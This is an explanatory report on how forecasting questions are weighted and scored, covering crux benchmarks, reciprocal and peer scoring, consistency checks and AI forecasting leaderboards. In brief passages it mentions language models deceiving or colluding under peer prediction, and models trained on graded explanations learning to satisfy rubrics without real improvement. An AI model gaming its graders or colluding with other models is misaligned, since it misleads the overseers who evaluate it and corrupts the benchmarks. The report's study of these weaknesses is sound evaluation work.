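Nuño Sempere rated a random sample of 200 Metaculus questions in *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions* (2021), a post on his blog Measure is unceasing. He scored each one on how directly it could influence decisions, how well it suited forecasters and how large an issue it concerned, then multiplied the three scores. Most seemed to him unlikely to change any decision. He saw little value in asking whether Israel would recognise Palestine by 2070, because he thought the event was too large for anyone to influence. A diplomat might disagree, and Sempere admits that some of his ratings are probably idiosyncratic.

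Raters favour the topics they know and care about. A rater who also competes could give high importance ratings to topics they forecast well, and a researcher whose funding depends on a topic has a similar incentive.

Sempere suggests that counting the people an event affects, and how badly it affects them, would make the ratings more robust. This favours large events, even if nobody can do anything about them. If weights rose in proportion to the number of people, one question about an event affecting a billion people would count as much as a million questions about events affecting a thousand each. Counting money instead favours the rich, since the same flood does more damage in dollars to expensive houses than to cheap ones. Whoever makes the estimate can also raise it by including lost wages or later effects on the economy.

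Trading volume looks more objective because traders risk their own money. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 586 million purchases on Polymarket, worth $23.67 billion. These are the shares of five categories:

| Category | Share of purchases | Share of money paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 16.1% | 36.8% |
| Politics | 9.3% | 28.5% |
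| Cryptocurrency | 67.2% | 25.2% |
| Technology | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Weather | 1.4% | 0.7% |

Weighting questions by money would give sports more than 50 times the influence of weather, and weighting them by number of purchases would give cryptocurrency two-thirds of the total weight. The Pew Research Center reports that sports, politics and cryptocurrency have the highest volume on both major prediction markets. Volume also reflects the choices of a small group. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that 1% of the accounts that post offers for others to accept generated 84.1% of the volume on that side of the trades.

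People can easily inflate volume through wash trading, which means trading with themselves or a partner to create the appearance of activity. Estimates of how common this is depend on the method. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only the most obvious patterns and finds a median share of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets, with a maximum of 22.2%. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) traces networks of accounts and flags 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets it covers. If volume determined importance weights, forecasters would have a new reason to wash trade. Qin and Yang found that Polymarket collected no trading fees before January 2026, so wash trading would have cost forecasters very little then. An organiser would also have to use volume from before the forecasts, because later volume can depend on the outcome and would then reward dishonest forecasts.

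### Value of information

Value of information measures a question by what its answer reveals about a larger one. A nearer-term question whose answer should change beliefs about a larger question is called a crux. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Let q be the probability that the crux resolves Yes, and let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of the larger event after a Yes and after a No. The value of information is the expected reduction in entropy:

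H(p) − [qH(p₁) + (1 − q)H(p₀)].

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of war on a border within two years, and a 25% chance that peace talks collapse by June. A collapse would raise the chance of war to 50%, and otherwise it would fall to 10%. The entropy of the war forecast is 0.722 bits now, and would be 1 bit after a collapse and 0.469 bits without one. The expected entropy after learning the outcome of the talks is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.469 = 0.602 bits. The question about the talks has a value of information of 0.722 − 0.602 = 0.120 bits, or 17% of the original uncertainty. Knowing its answer would improve the forecaster's expected log score on the war question by the same 0.120 bits, if the score uses base-2 logarithms.

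A dramatic crux can have a lower value of information than a mundane one. For example, there might be a 1% chance that one side mobilises its whole army, which would raise the chance of war to 90%. The question of whether it will mobilise has a value of information of only 0.017 bits, because the answer will almost certainly be No.

People can manipulate this measure too, by overstating how much an answer would change their minds. Nobody can fully check such claims, since only one of the two answers turns out to be true. A question writer could also get close to the maximum score by restating the larger question. The answer to "Will war break out at least a day before the two-year deadline?" would remove nearly all the uncertainty but give no early warning.

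### Questions meant to change minds

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used value of information to look for better questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees named events, usually for three successive dates, that were each at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They then wrote 75 questions with detailed resolution criteria.

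Eight superforecasters spent about a minute estimating each of the 75 questions, and were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. For comparison, superforecasters also rated ten of the AI questions with the most participants on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The researchers counted people instead of trades because some users update their forecasts far more often than others.

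The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average. At that probability there are only about 0.025 bits of uncertainty to remove, so McCaslin and colleagues divided each question's value of information by the most that any question could have provided. These are the three highest-rated interview questions and the two highest-rated platform questions:

| Event | Origin | Share of maximum value |
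|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
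| A computer passes the Turing test, the subject of a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions for 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interview questions. Most of them had already done well in the quick ratings, some of which came from the same superforecasters, while the platform questions were chosen for being popular. The raters also disagreed so much that one person's high score could dominate a question's average. Nobody has yet checked whether the raters would change their minds as they said, because the first questions resolve around 2030. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense that people who look for informative questions find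 more of them. McCaslin and colleagues note that popular questions are often important in themselves rather than as indicators of something else.

The results also depend on whose uncertainty the question is meant to reduce. A separate group of experts, who put the risk of extinction at 16.8% on average, found that the most informative of 13 questions was whether the world would still lack an aligned, human-level AI system in 2070. The superforecasters ranked that question seventh. A question about whether small groups could afford to make an extinction-level pathogen ranked fourth among the superforecasters and twelfth among the experts. Even people who knew the experts' views well did poorly at predicting which questions the experts would find informative.

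### Scoring cruxes by market moves

*CruxBench*, released in September 2026, replaces people's stated beliefs with Polymarket prices. It tests whether language models can find informative cruxes for questions that traders are already betting on:

1. The researchers pick a market question and a 30-day window. They give the model up to ten news articles from before the window, and it writes one crux that should resolve within those 30 days.
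2. A second model searches the news for the crux's answer and the time when the answer became known. A third model checks the time.
3. The researchers take the market's average "Yes" price over the 24 hours before that time, p, and over the 24 hours after it, p′.
4. They score the move with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence: p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)].

A market's history contains only one of a crux's two possible answers, and the formula solves this problem. In the border example, a move from 20% to 50% scores 0.322 bits and a move from 20% to 10% scores 0.053. Weighted by their chances of 25% and 75%, these scores average 0.120 bits, which equals the value of information. The average score over many cruxes therefore estimates how informative a model's cruxes are, although the score of a single crux does not.

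The fall in entropy would also be correct on average, but it gives a negative score to news that makes traders less certain. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, the divergence is 0.74 bits and the fall in entropy is −0.53 bits.

The researchers began with 108,101 markets. They removed those about sports, cryptocurrency and weather, along with markets that were too short or thinly traded and near-duplicates, which left 293 questions. Each of eight models wrote one crux per question:

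| Source of the crux's timing | Average score in bits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
| Random time in the window | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Best time in the window, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

The hindsight score is an upper limit that no model could be expected to reach, because the largest price moves often come from surprises or noise. The random score is more informative. Because prices move all the time, a crux that resolved at a random moment would still get nearly half of the best model's score.

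Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and those results were not corrected for testing eight models. With a standard correction, only Claude Opus 4.6's margin could still be significant. Its lead over the other two is also fragile. One market was on whether the K-pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. Four models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B, wrote cruxes that were resolved when the group announced its return, and each scored 0.502 bits. Gemini's crux required the announcement of a specific group activity and scored almost nothing. If the same announcement had resolved Gemini's crux, its average over all 293 questions would have risen from 0.014 to nearly 0.016.

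There is better evidence that the scores reflect general skill. Across the eight models, the scores correlated at 0.90 with an index of overall capability. All eight are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may do better.

### Vague cruxes and mismatched thresholds

A crux that the resolver cannot settle scores zero but stays in the average. If the researchers dropped such cruxes, a model could raise its average by writing vague cruxes in place of weak ones. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 41 unresolvable cruxes out of 293. Dropping them would raise its average from 0.010 to almost 0.012, level with two models that now rank above it.

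Even when a crux is clearly worded, small differences in its resolution criteria can determine whether its resolution reflects the news. Among pairs of the models' cruxes that were closely similar in meaning and had numerical thresholds, 84% used different thresholds and 24% resolved differently.

Traders in one market bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When the authorities announced two arrests on 25 October, the market price rose from about 24% to about 43%, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Both cruxes concerned the right development, but DeepSeek's also required formal charges, which followed four days later. Traders had already reacted to the arrests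 and learned almost nothing new from the charges, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

### Did the crux move the price?

The scoring method assumes that prices equal beliefs. On these 293 questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.195 for the best of the eight models. At every price level, the average price after a crux resolved was also within one percentage point of the average price before it. One would expect this if traders use information well, since they could profit from a predictable rise or fall.

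Some prices are less reliable than these averages suggest. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found mixed evidence that traders overrate unlikely events. Purchases below 10 cents lost an average of 19.3 cents per dollar, but the interval around that loss includes zero, and the same purchases gained 4.1% when they gave each group of related markets equal weight. *CruxBench* largely avoids the problem by leaving out windows in which the price stayed within 10 points of 0% or 100%.

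Thin trading is a bigger concern, because a market needed only a little over $1,000 of trades in its window to qualify. The researchers give less weight to price changes with little trading around them, but someone with a few thousand dollars could probably still move the smallest markets. A model's developer can't change past prices, but in a live version of the benchmark, it could move the price by trading just after its model's crux resolved.

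The second assumption, that the crux caused the move, is weaker. Other news may arrive on the same day, and traders may react before the official answer. Also, 64.2% of the cruxes resolved No, mostly because nothing happened before the deadline, and the price change around such a deadline may have little to do with the crux. Comparing the models with random timing accounts for ordinary price movements, but it cannot show what caused any particular movement.

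The researchers ran two checks that do not rely on price moves. In the first, they gave each crux and its answer to three other language models and asked them to forecast the market question. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176, so those cruxes contained useful information. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less. Many of its high-scoring cruxes were about public statements of intent, which can move a price even if they are weak evidence about the final outcome.

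The second check compared the cruxes' answers with the final outcomes. Cruxes resolved Yes for 32.4% of the market questions that ended in Yes and 29.5% of those that ended in No, a gap that could be chance. For the three best models the gap was 11 to 12 percentage points, but each had fewer than 300 cruxes, so these gaps could also be chance. The test understates any link between cruxes and outcomes, because a Yes makes the larger event more likely for some cruxes and less likely for others, and the two kinds cancel out. Even so, the link appears to be weak for a typical crux.

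### Can a model predict its own cruxes?

Asking a forecasting model which questions its forecast depends on would take fewer resources. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in October 2026. It defines a crux differently, as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion.

For 59 college basketball games, a small OpenAI model read scouting reports on both teams and listed the cruxes it expected. It also wrote nine separate forecasts of each game from the same reports, then extracted the actual cruxes, which were the points on which each pair of forecasts disagreed. The researchers grouped cruxes with the same meaning. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both expected and actual cruxes, whereas randomly shuffling those two labels among the cruxes would have given 39.2%.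 For 15 Metaculus questions, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

The cruxes the model predicted matched its actual disagreements less often than shuffled labels did, so the two lists were largely about different things. Before one game, the model predicted that free throws would be a crux, but one of the actual cruxes was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Some of the gap comes from vagueness. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed it from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but the share of mixed groups stayed at about 17%.

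The evidence comes mostly from small models, and on the Metaculus questions the model that listed the cruxes had not seen the search results behind the forecasts. Reber and colleagues also count every crux equally, so the missed ones may be trivial. They suggest weighting cruxes by value of information but have not tried it. For now, an organiser should not base importance weights on a model's own account of what matters. Comparing several of the model's forecasts is more reliable, but this identifies what the model is unsure of, which may be a fact anyone could look up, such as the number of turnovers in a past game.

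### Informative but not consequential

A question can be informative without being consequential. The NewJeans announcement scored almost four times as much as the Louvre arrests, and neither matters much to most people. Measuring in bits also gives little weight to unlikely disasters, as the log score does. Learning for certain whether a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance will happen would score less than the average of Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes.

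Measuring consequences requires asking what somebody would do differently. In the earlier flood council example, a barrier costs 1, a flood causes a loss of 20, and the decision threshold is 5%. In one district the chance of a flood is 55%, and a survey of the river will move it to 40% or 70% with equal probability. In another district the chance is 5.5%, and a survey will move it to 3% or 8% with equal probability. The first survey is expected to provide 0.067 bits of information, and the second only 0.009.

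But the council will build in the first district whatever the survey finds, so the answer is worth nothing to it. In the second district, it would build without a survey, at a cost of 1. With a survey, it would skip the barrier half the time, with an expected loss of 0.6 whenever it did, so its expected cost would fall to 0.8. The less informative survey is therefore worth 0.2 to the council.

This measures a question's importance in money, but only for one user. If a barrier cost 10 instead of 1, the council would build it only if the probability were above 50%. The first survey would then save the council 1 on average, and the second would save it nothing.

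## How can forecasts be scored on questions that may never resolve cleanly?

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and many important questions will not resolve soon, or ever. Some are distant, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Others are conditional. A forecast of how the economy will do if the opposition wins an election cannot be scored if the opposition loses. Causal questions are harder still, because the effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Some questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2035, use terms that have no agreed test.

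*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute to describe what researchers want to test next. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, so the researchers want to know how much worse they do on conditional questions, causal questions and questions about AI progress. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is developing a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

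### Conditional forecasts and causes

The simplest way to score a conditional forecast is to annul it if the condition isn't met. Forecasters then do best by reporting the probability of the event given the condition, but few forecasts may be scored. If each condition has a 1.5% chance of being met, only about three of 200 questions will be scored.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a decision would cause. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it did not. The model gave the legislation a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that only a severe shock would bring it about. Its forecast was higher with a pause for that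 reason, not because it expected the pause to cause a disaster.

For example, suppose there is a 2% chance of a shock, and Congress passes a pause after 70% of shocks but only 0.1% of the time otherwise. A pause lowers the chance of a disaster from 76% to 66% after a shock, and from 8% to 5% without one. The correct conditional forecasts of a disaster are 62% with a pause and 8% without, even though a pause lowers the risk whether or not there is a shock.

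Alexander reports that the experts see a causal forecast as a combination of many conditional forecasts, which hold other facts constant, such as the state of the economy. Ten yes-or-no facts would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works.

FutureSearch instead tells its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast each option separately. It recommends this only when one person supplies the context and will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse, as with many grants. The company sells this service and judges it by the quality of the forecaster's reasoning, not by scoring its causal forecasts. A funder could score such forecasts by choosing at random between similar applications, because the choice would then not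 depend on anything else that affects the outcome, but few governments would choose laws that way.

### Splitting a vague question

An organiser can replace a vague question with several precise ones and average their scores. Parallel Forecast's *Open Problems*, from a project to build a shared dictionary of forecasting terms, discusses a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" that suits this approach. The definition requires a computer system to outperform the median employee in 95% of occupations, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. The organiser can change any of these three numbers to create another question.

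Suppose an organiser asks about four cost limits, and AI meets all but the strictest by the deadline:

| Cost limit, relative to an employee | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | Yes | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | Yes | 95% | 50% |
| 100 times | Yes | 95% | 50% |
| Same cost | No | 80% | 10% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Forecaster A has the better score but was badly wrong on the fourth question, the only one that mattered to an employer who wanted to know whether AI would be cheap enough to replace staff. Doubling that question's weight would give B the better score, but the organiser would have to know in advance that the question mattered more.

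Splitting a vague question into parts can also leave out what the asker cares about. An organiser might split "Will relations between these two countries get worse?" into questions about whether one recalls its ambassador, a border crossing closes, and trade falls. If one country then shut down the other's power grid with a cyberattack, all three could still resolve No. Question writers may favour parts that are easy to check, and adding more such parts would not help.

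### Scoring against a panel

Another option is to keep the vague question and let several people judge it. Suppose the question is whether AI will do most of the work of software developers by the end of 2030. In January 2031, ten resolvers vote separately, and six say Yes. The organiser could declare a Yes by majority, or could treat the share who said Yes, s, as the outcome and give each forecast f a score of (f − s)²:

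| Forecast | Score against the majority | Score against the share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |

The majority rule treats a narrow Yes vote as a clear Yes, which favours the forecaster who said 95%. Scoring against the share of Yes votes preserves the disagreement, and a forecaster still gets its best expected score by honestly reporting the share it expects.

The weakness is that one number now covers two kinds of uncertainty. One forecaster may be sure that developers' work will change in a way that splits the ten-person panel six to four for Yes. Another may think that progress is equally likely to continue or stall, and that nine resolvers will say Yes if it continues and three if it stalls. Both should report 60%, although only the second is unsure what will happen. The organiser can distinguish the two cases by asking for a probability for each possible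 number of Yes votes.

The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all qualified people would say Yes, the share who say Yes in a random panel of ten has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A larger panel reduces this noise, but not the bias from choosing only developers, or only their managers. It also takes more work, because every resolver has to research the question.

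### Scoring against other forecasters

Forecasters can also act as the panel before anything has happened. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong forecasting records into two groups. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group, and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to research it carefully too.

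Participants who are rewarded for agreeing can also win without serious work. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and earn a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The lazy answers stop working if Bob and Charlie know that at least one participant always does the serious work, and if everyone believes that serious work leads to the same number.

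Private information is another problem, since a forecaster who finds an obscure article has an incentive to ignore it if the other group will miss it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5%. They also recommend keeping team membership anonymous, so that friends in different groups cannot agree on their answers.

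One study tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that did resolve, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of June 2021. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The accuracy group competed for prizes for the best Brier-style accuracy, the reciprocal group competed for prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the control group's prizes were drawn at random. On a standardised error measure where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The first two did not differ significantly, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which covered people's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

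So predicting what experts will say can motivate people almost as well as predicting events. But the participants could assume that superforecasters would do careful work, and the answers were only weeks away. The experiment is weak evidence about whether two groups would find the truth about the next century.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies or bundles of policies. They had to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, so that their estimates would reflect the policy's effect and not the conditions that might lead to its adoption. The teams largely agreed, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the scoring rewarded agreement. Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting advice holds up in hindsight.

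Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how informative questions are or how insightful explanations are. On such topics, the group a forecaster is scored against may matter more than the forecaster's research. In the study of conditional trees, the experts put the risk of human extinction from AI far higher than the superforecasters did, so forecasters should give very different answers depending on which of the two groups they are scored against.

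A good record on other topics doesn't solve this. Alexander notes that, in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) that year. AI did solve one. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believed the chance was 30% but expected the others to say 5% would have lost 0.0625 by saying 30% and nothing by saying 5%.

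For distant questions, an organiser could instead score today's forecast against a later one, for example by comparing a 2026 forecast about 2100 with the crowd's forecast in 2030. Today's forecaster then does best by reporting an honest probability if the later forecast is well calibrated, but by copying the crowd's bias if that bias will persist until 2030.

### When AI forecasters agree

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which reward an answer for how well it predicts other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model to judge them. Its theorems show that a model scores worse if it alone deceives, but they do not cover models that collude.

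Models may also agree without colluding, because developers train them on similar text. If two AI panels both misread the same article and forecast 90% for an event with a true probability of 30%, they get perfect reciprocal scores. Their expected Brier score would be 0.57, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier studies of people. That comparison probably exaggerates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because it counts any gap between forecast and outcome as an error. If two forecasters both reported the true probabilities, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither had made a mistake.

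Evidence from questions with known answers is more convincing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question were correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 after adjustments for extreme values, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Similar training text or the way the questions were written could explain this. Mistakes in the answer key seem to be a minor cause,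 since removing the suspect questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

A scorer can also look for forecasts that contradict each other, without waiting for any outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests ten logical rules. The simplest is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives 60% to both, a trader could sell it a contract on each for 60 cents. The trader would collect $1.20, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 20 cents.

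One measure of a contradiction is the profit a trader could guarantee against an automated market maker that uses the forecaster's probabilities as prices. Forecasts of 60% for an event and 60% for its opposite give a violation of about 0.04. A pair fails the check if its violation is at least 0.01, roughly the result of forecasting 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of the pairs made from questions on forecasting platforms.

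Another rule tests conditional forecasts, even if the condition never comes true. If a forecaster gives peace talks a 25% chance of collapsing, and gives war a 50% chance if they collapse, it must give a 12.5% chance to both happening. A forecast of 20% for both would contradict the first two forecasts.

Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that violated this rule more tended to be less accurate. Violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations and probably overstates the link. Combining all ten rules gave correlations of 0.49 to 0.85. Some rules did not help predict accuracy, and on the news questions, models that broke the rule about opposites more often were slightly more accurate. Part of the link exists because stronger models are both more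 consistent and better at forecasting.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. So does someone who gives 90% to an event and 10% to its opposite when the true probabilities are reversed. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one or two of the consistency rules, the forecasts broke those rules less often but did not reliably become more accurate.

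*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why correcting inconsistent forecasts can reduce their total error but make one of them worse. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, because every win by 5% is also a win by 1%. The smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the total squared error still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first forecast was right and is now off by 5 percentage points, so someone who needed only that forecast is worse off.

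One approach is to train a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. On recent ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Combining ten forecasts of the same question improved it by 6.6%, so some of the gain may come from having more forecasts. A language model not trained for this task removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse.

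Yuan and colleagues show that consistency and accuracy can improve together. But their training also rewarded accuracy on resolved questions, so they don't show that a developer could get the same gains on questions with no outcomes.

### Grading the written reasoning

Forecasters often explain their numbers, and a grader can assess the explanation immediately. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 55,463 forecasts from the US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o checked each explanation for 60 patterns, such as use of past frequencies, oversimplification and extreme confidence, and scored each pattern 0, 1 or 2. A statistical model then combined these scores into one grade.

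The grades correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. The correlations for older methods of text analysis were 0.06 and 0.39. Luck in the outcomes unavoidably lowers the correlation for single forecasts to some extent. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous year predicted their accuracy better than the grades did, but new forecasters have no such record.

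The grades were more useful for identifying weak forecasts than for picking the best. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by grade and compared each group's Brier scores with the crowd's. The lowest group was worse than the crowd by 0.13 and the third-lowest by only 0.04. The difference between the lowest and highest groups was 0.01 among the middle three and 0.02 among the top three. An organiser could use the grades to decide which forecasts to review, but not to choose a winner.

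On a subset of the same explanations, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts less well than the automated grades did, with a correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.23. The human ratings correlated much more strongly (0.62) with a measure of length, which was almost unrelated to that accuracy.

The method still depends on outcomes, because Karvetski and colleagues used resolved questions to learn how much weight to give each pattern. The grades did nearly as well on a separate, more recent set of forecasts, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.46. In both tests, the people who wrote the explanations had no reason to aim for high grades. A language model rewarded for high grades might learn to mention past frequencies and express modest confidence without forecasting any better, much as the models trained on rubrics learned to meet easy criteria.

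### Replaying a simulated world

Even causal questions have answers in a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions such as whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then continues the game, which settles the question.

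To ask a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let the altered game continue. Lee and colleagues have also proposed, but not yet tried, scoring a forecast against how often an event happens over many replays. This would remove much of the luck from scoring. Telling the forecaster who said 60% from the one who said 70% took about 340 questions with one outcome each, but would take only four questions with 100 independent replays each.

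*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same game to test how well eleven language models predict the effects of changes. It compared each altered game with an unaltered copy and scored the predicted size of the effect, giving 1 for an exact prediction and 0 for a prediction of no effect. Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but in the main set of games all eleven scored below zero on size, worse than if they had predicted no effect. Claude Opus 5 did best at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. Many models revised their forecasts about as much after trivial changes as after real ones.

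Skill at ordinary forecasting did not reliably carry over to predicting the direction of effects. GLM-5.3 was the best at predicting quantities in unaltered games, but its adjusted score for the direction of effects was 0.16, compared with 0.33 for Claude Opus 5. Someone choosing between policies could therefore pick the wrong model by relying on a benchmark of ordinary questions.

It is less clear how far results from Freeciv apply to the real world. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's real-world questions. Li and colleagues' overall index had correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with three real-world leaderboards, but each comparison included only four to six models. Neither result shows that skill at predicting the effects of changes carries over to the real world, because the real-world benchmarks do not measure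 that skill. Alexander suggests that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in reality, which would make the game useful even if its questions are easier.

Freeciv also has fixed rules and computer-controlled players that follow simple strategies, whereas real governments can respond to a policy in new ways. Replaying the game does not clarify vague questions either. The software records how many cities Komi has, but it cannot determine whether Komi has become a "great power" until somebody defines the term.

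## How do current AI forecasting benchmarks treat vague and unequal questions?

FutureEval, ForecastBench, FutureX and Prophet Arena all test AI systems on forecasting real events. Their organisers have made different choices about who decides each outcome, what happens to bad questions and how much each question counts.

### Metaculus FutureEval

Metaculus's *FutureEval* describes a benchmark with three parts. Metaculus runs major AI models on most of its open questions with a fixed prompt, holds tournaments for bots that developers build, and has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. The main tournament takes place three times a year and has 300 to 500 questions. Some come from Metaculus's public site, and the rest are new. Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a two-week contest of about 60 questions that software writes and resolves. Metaculus expects MiniBench's results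 to be slightly noisier.

Metaculus gives its own bots a question's resolution criteria and fine print as well as its headline. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, also opened the links in the criteria, took screenshots and had an AI system read them, according to its developer. This is a sensible way to find out what the resolver will look at, though Metaculus does not claim that it explains the win.

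Under its competition rules, Metaculus decides every resolution at its sole discretion. When it compares bots with professionals, it leaves out questions that it annulled or that had other resolution problems, but it still counts questions whose ambiguity nobody noticed.

Metaculus ranks the bots by the sum of their peer scores, which rewards answering more questions as well as forecasting accurately. It uses the sum because a high average on a few questions may be luck. In spring 2026, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the second-highest average among the top ten, 18.3 points on 228 questions, but finished fifth, behind manticAI, which averaged 16.0 on 293. Another bot, futuresearch, would have placed in the top five by average, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st.

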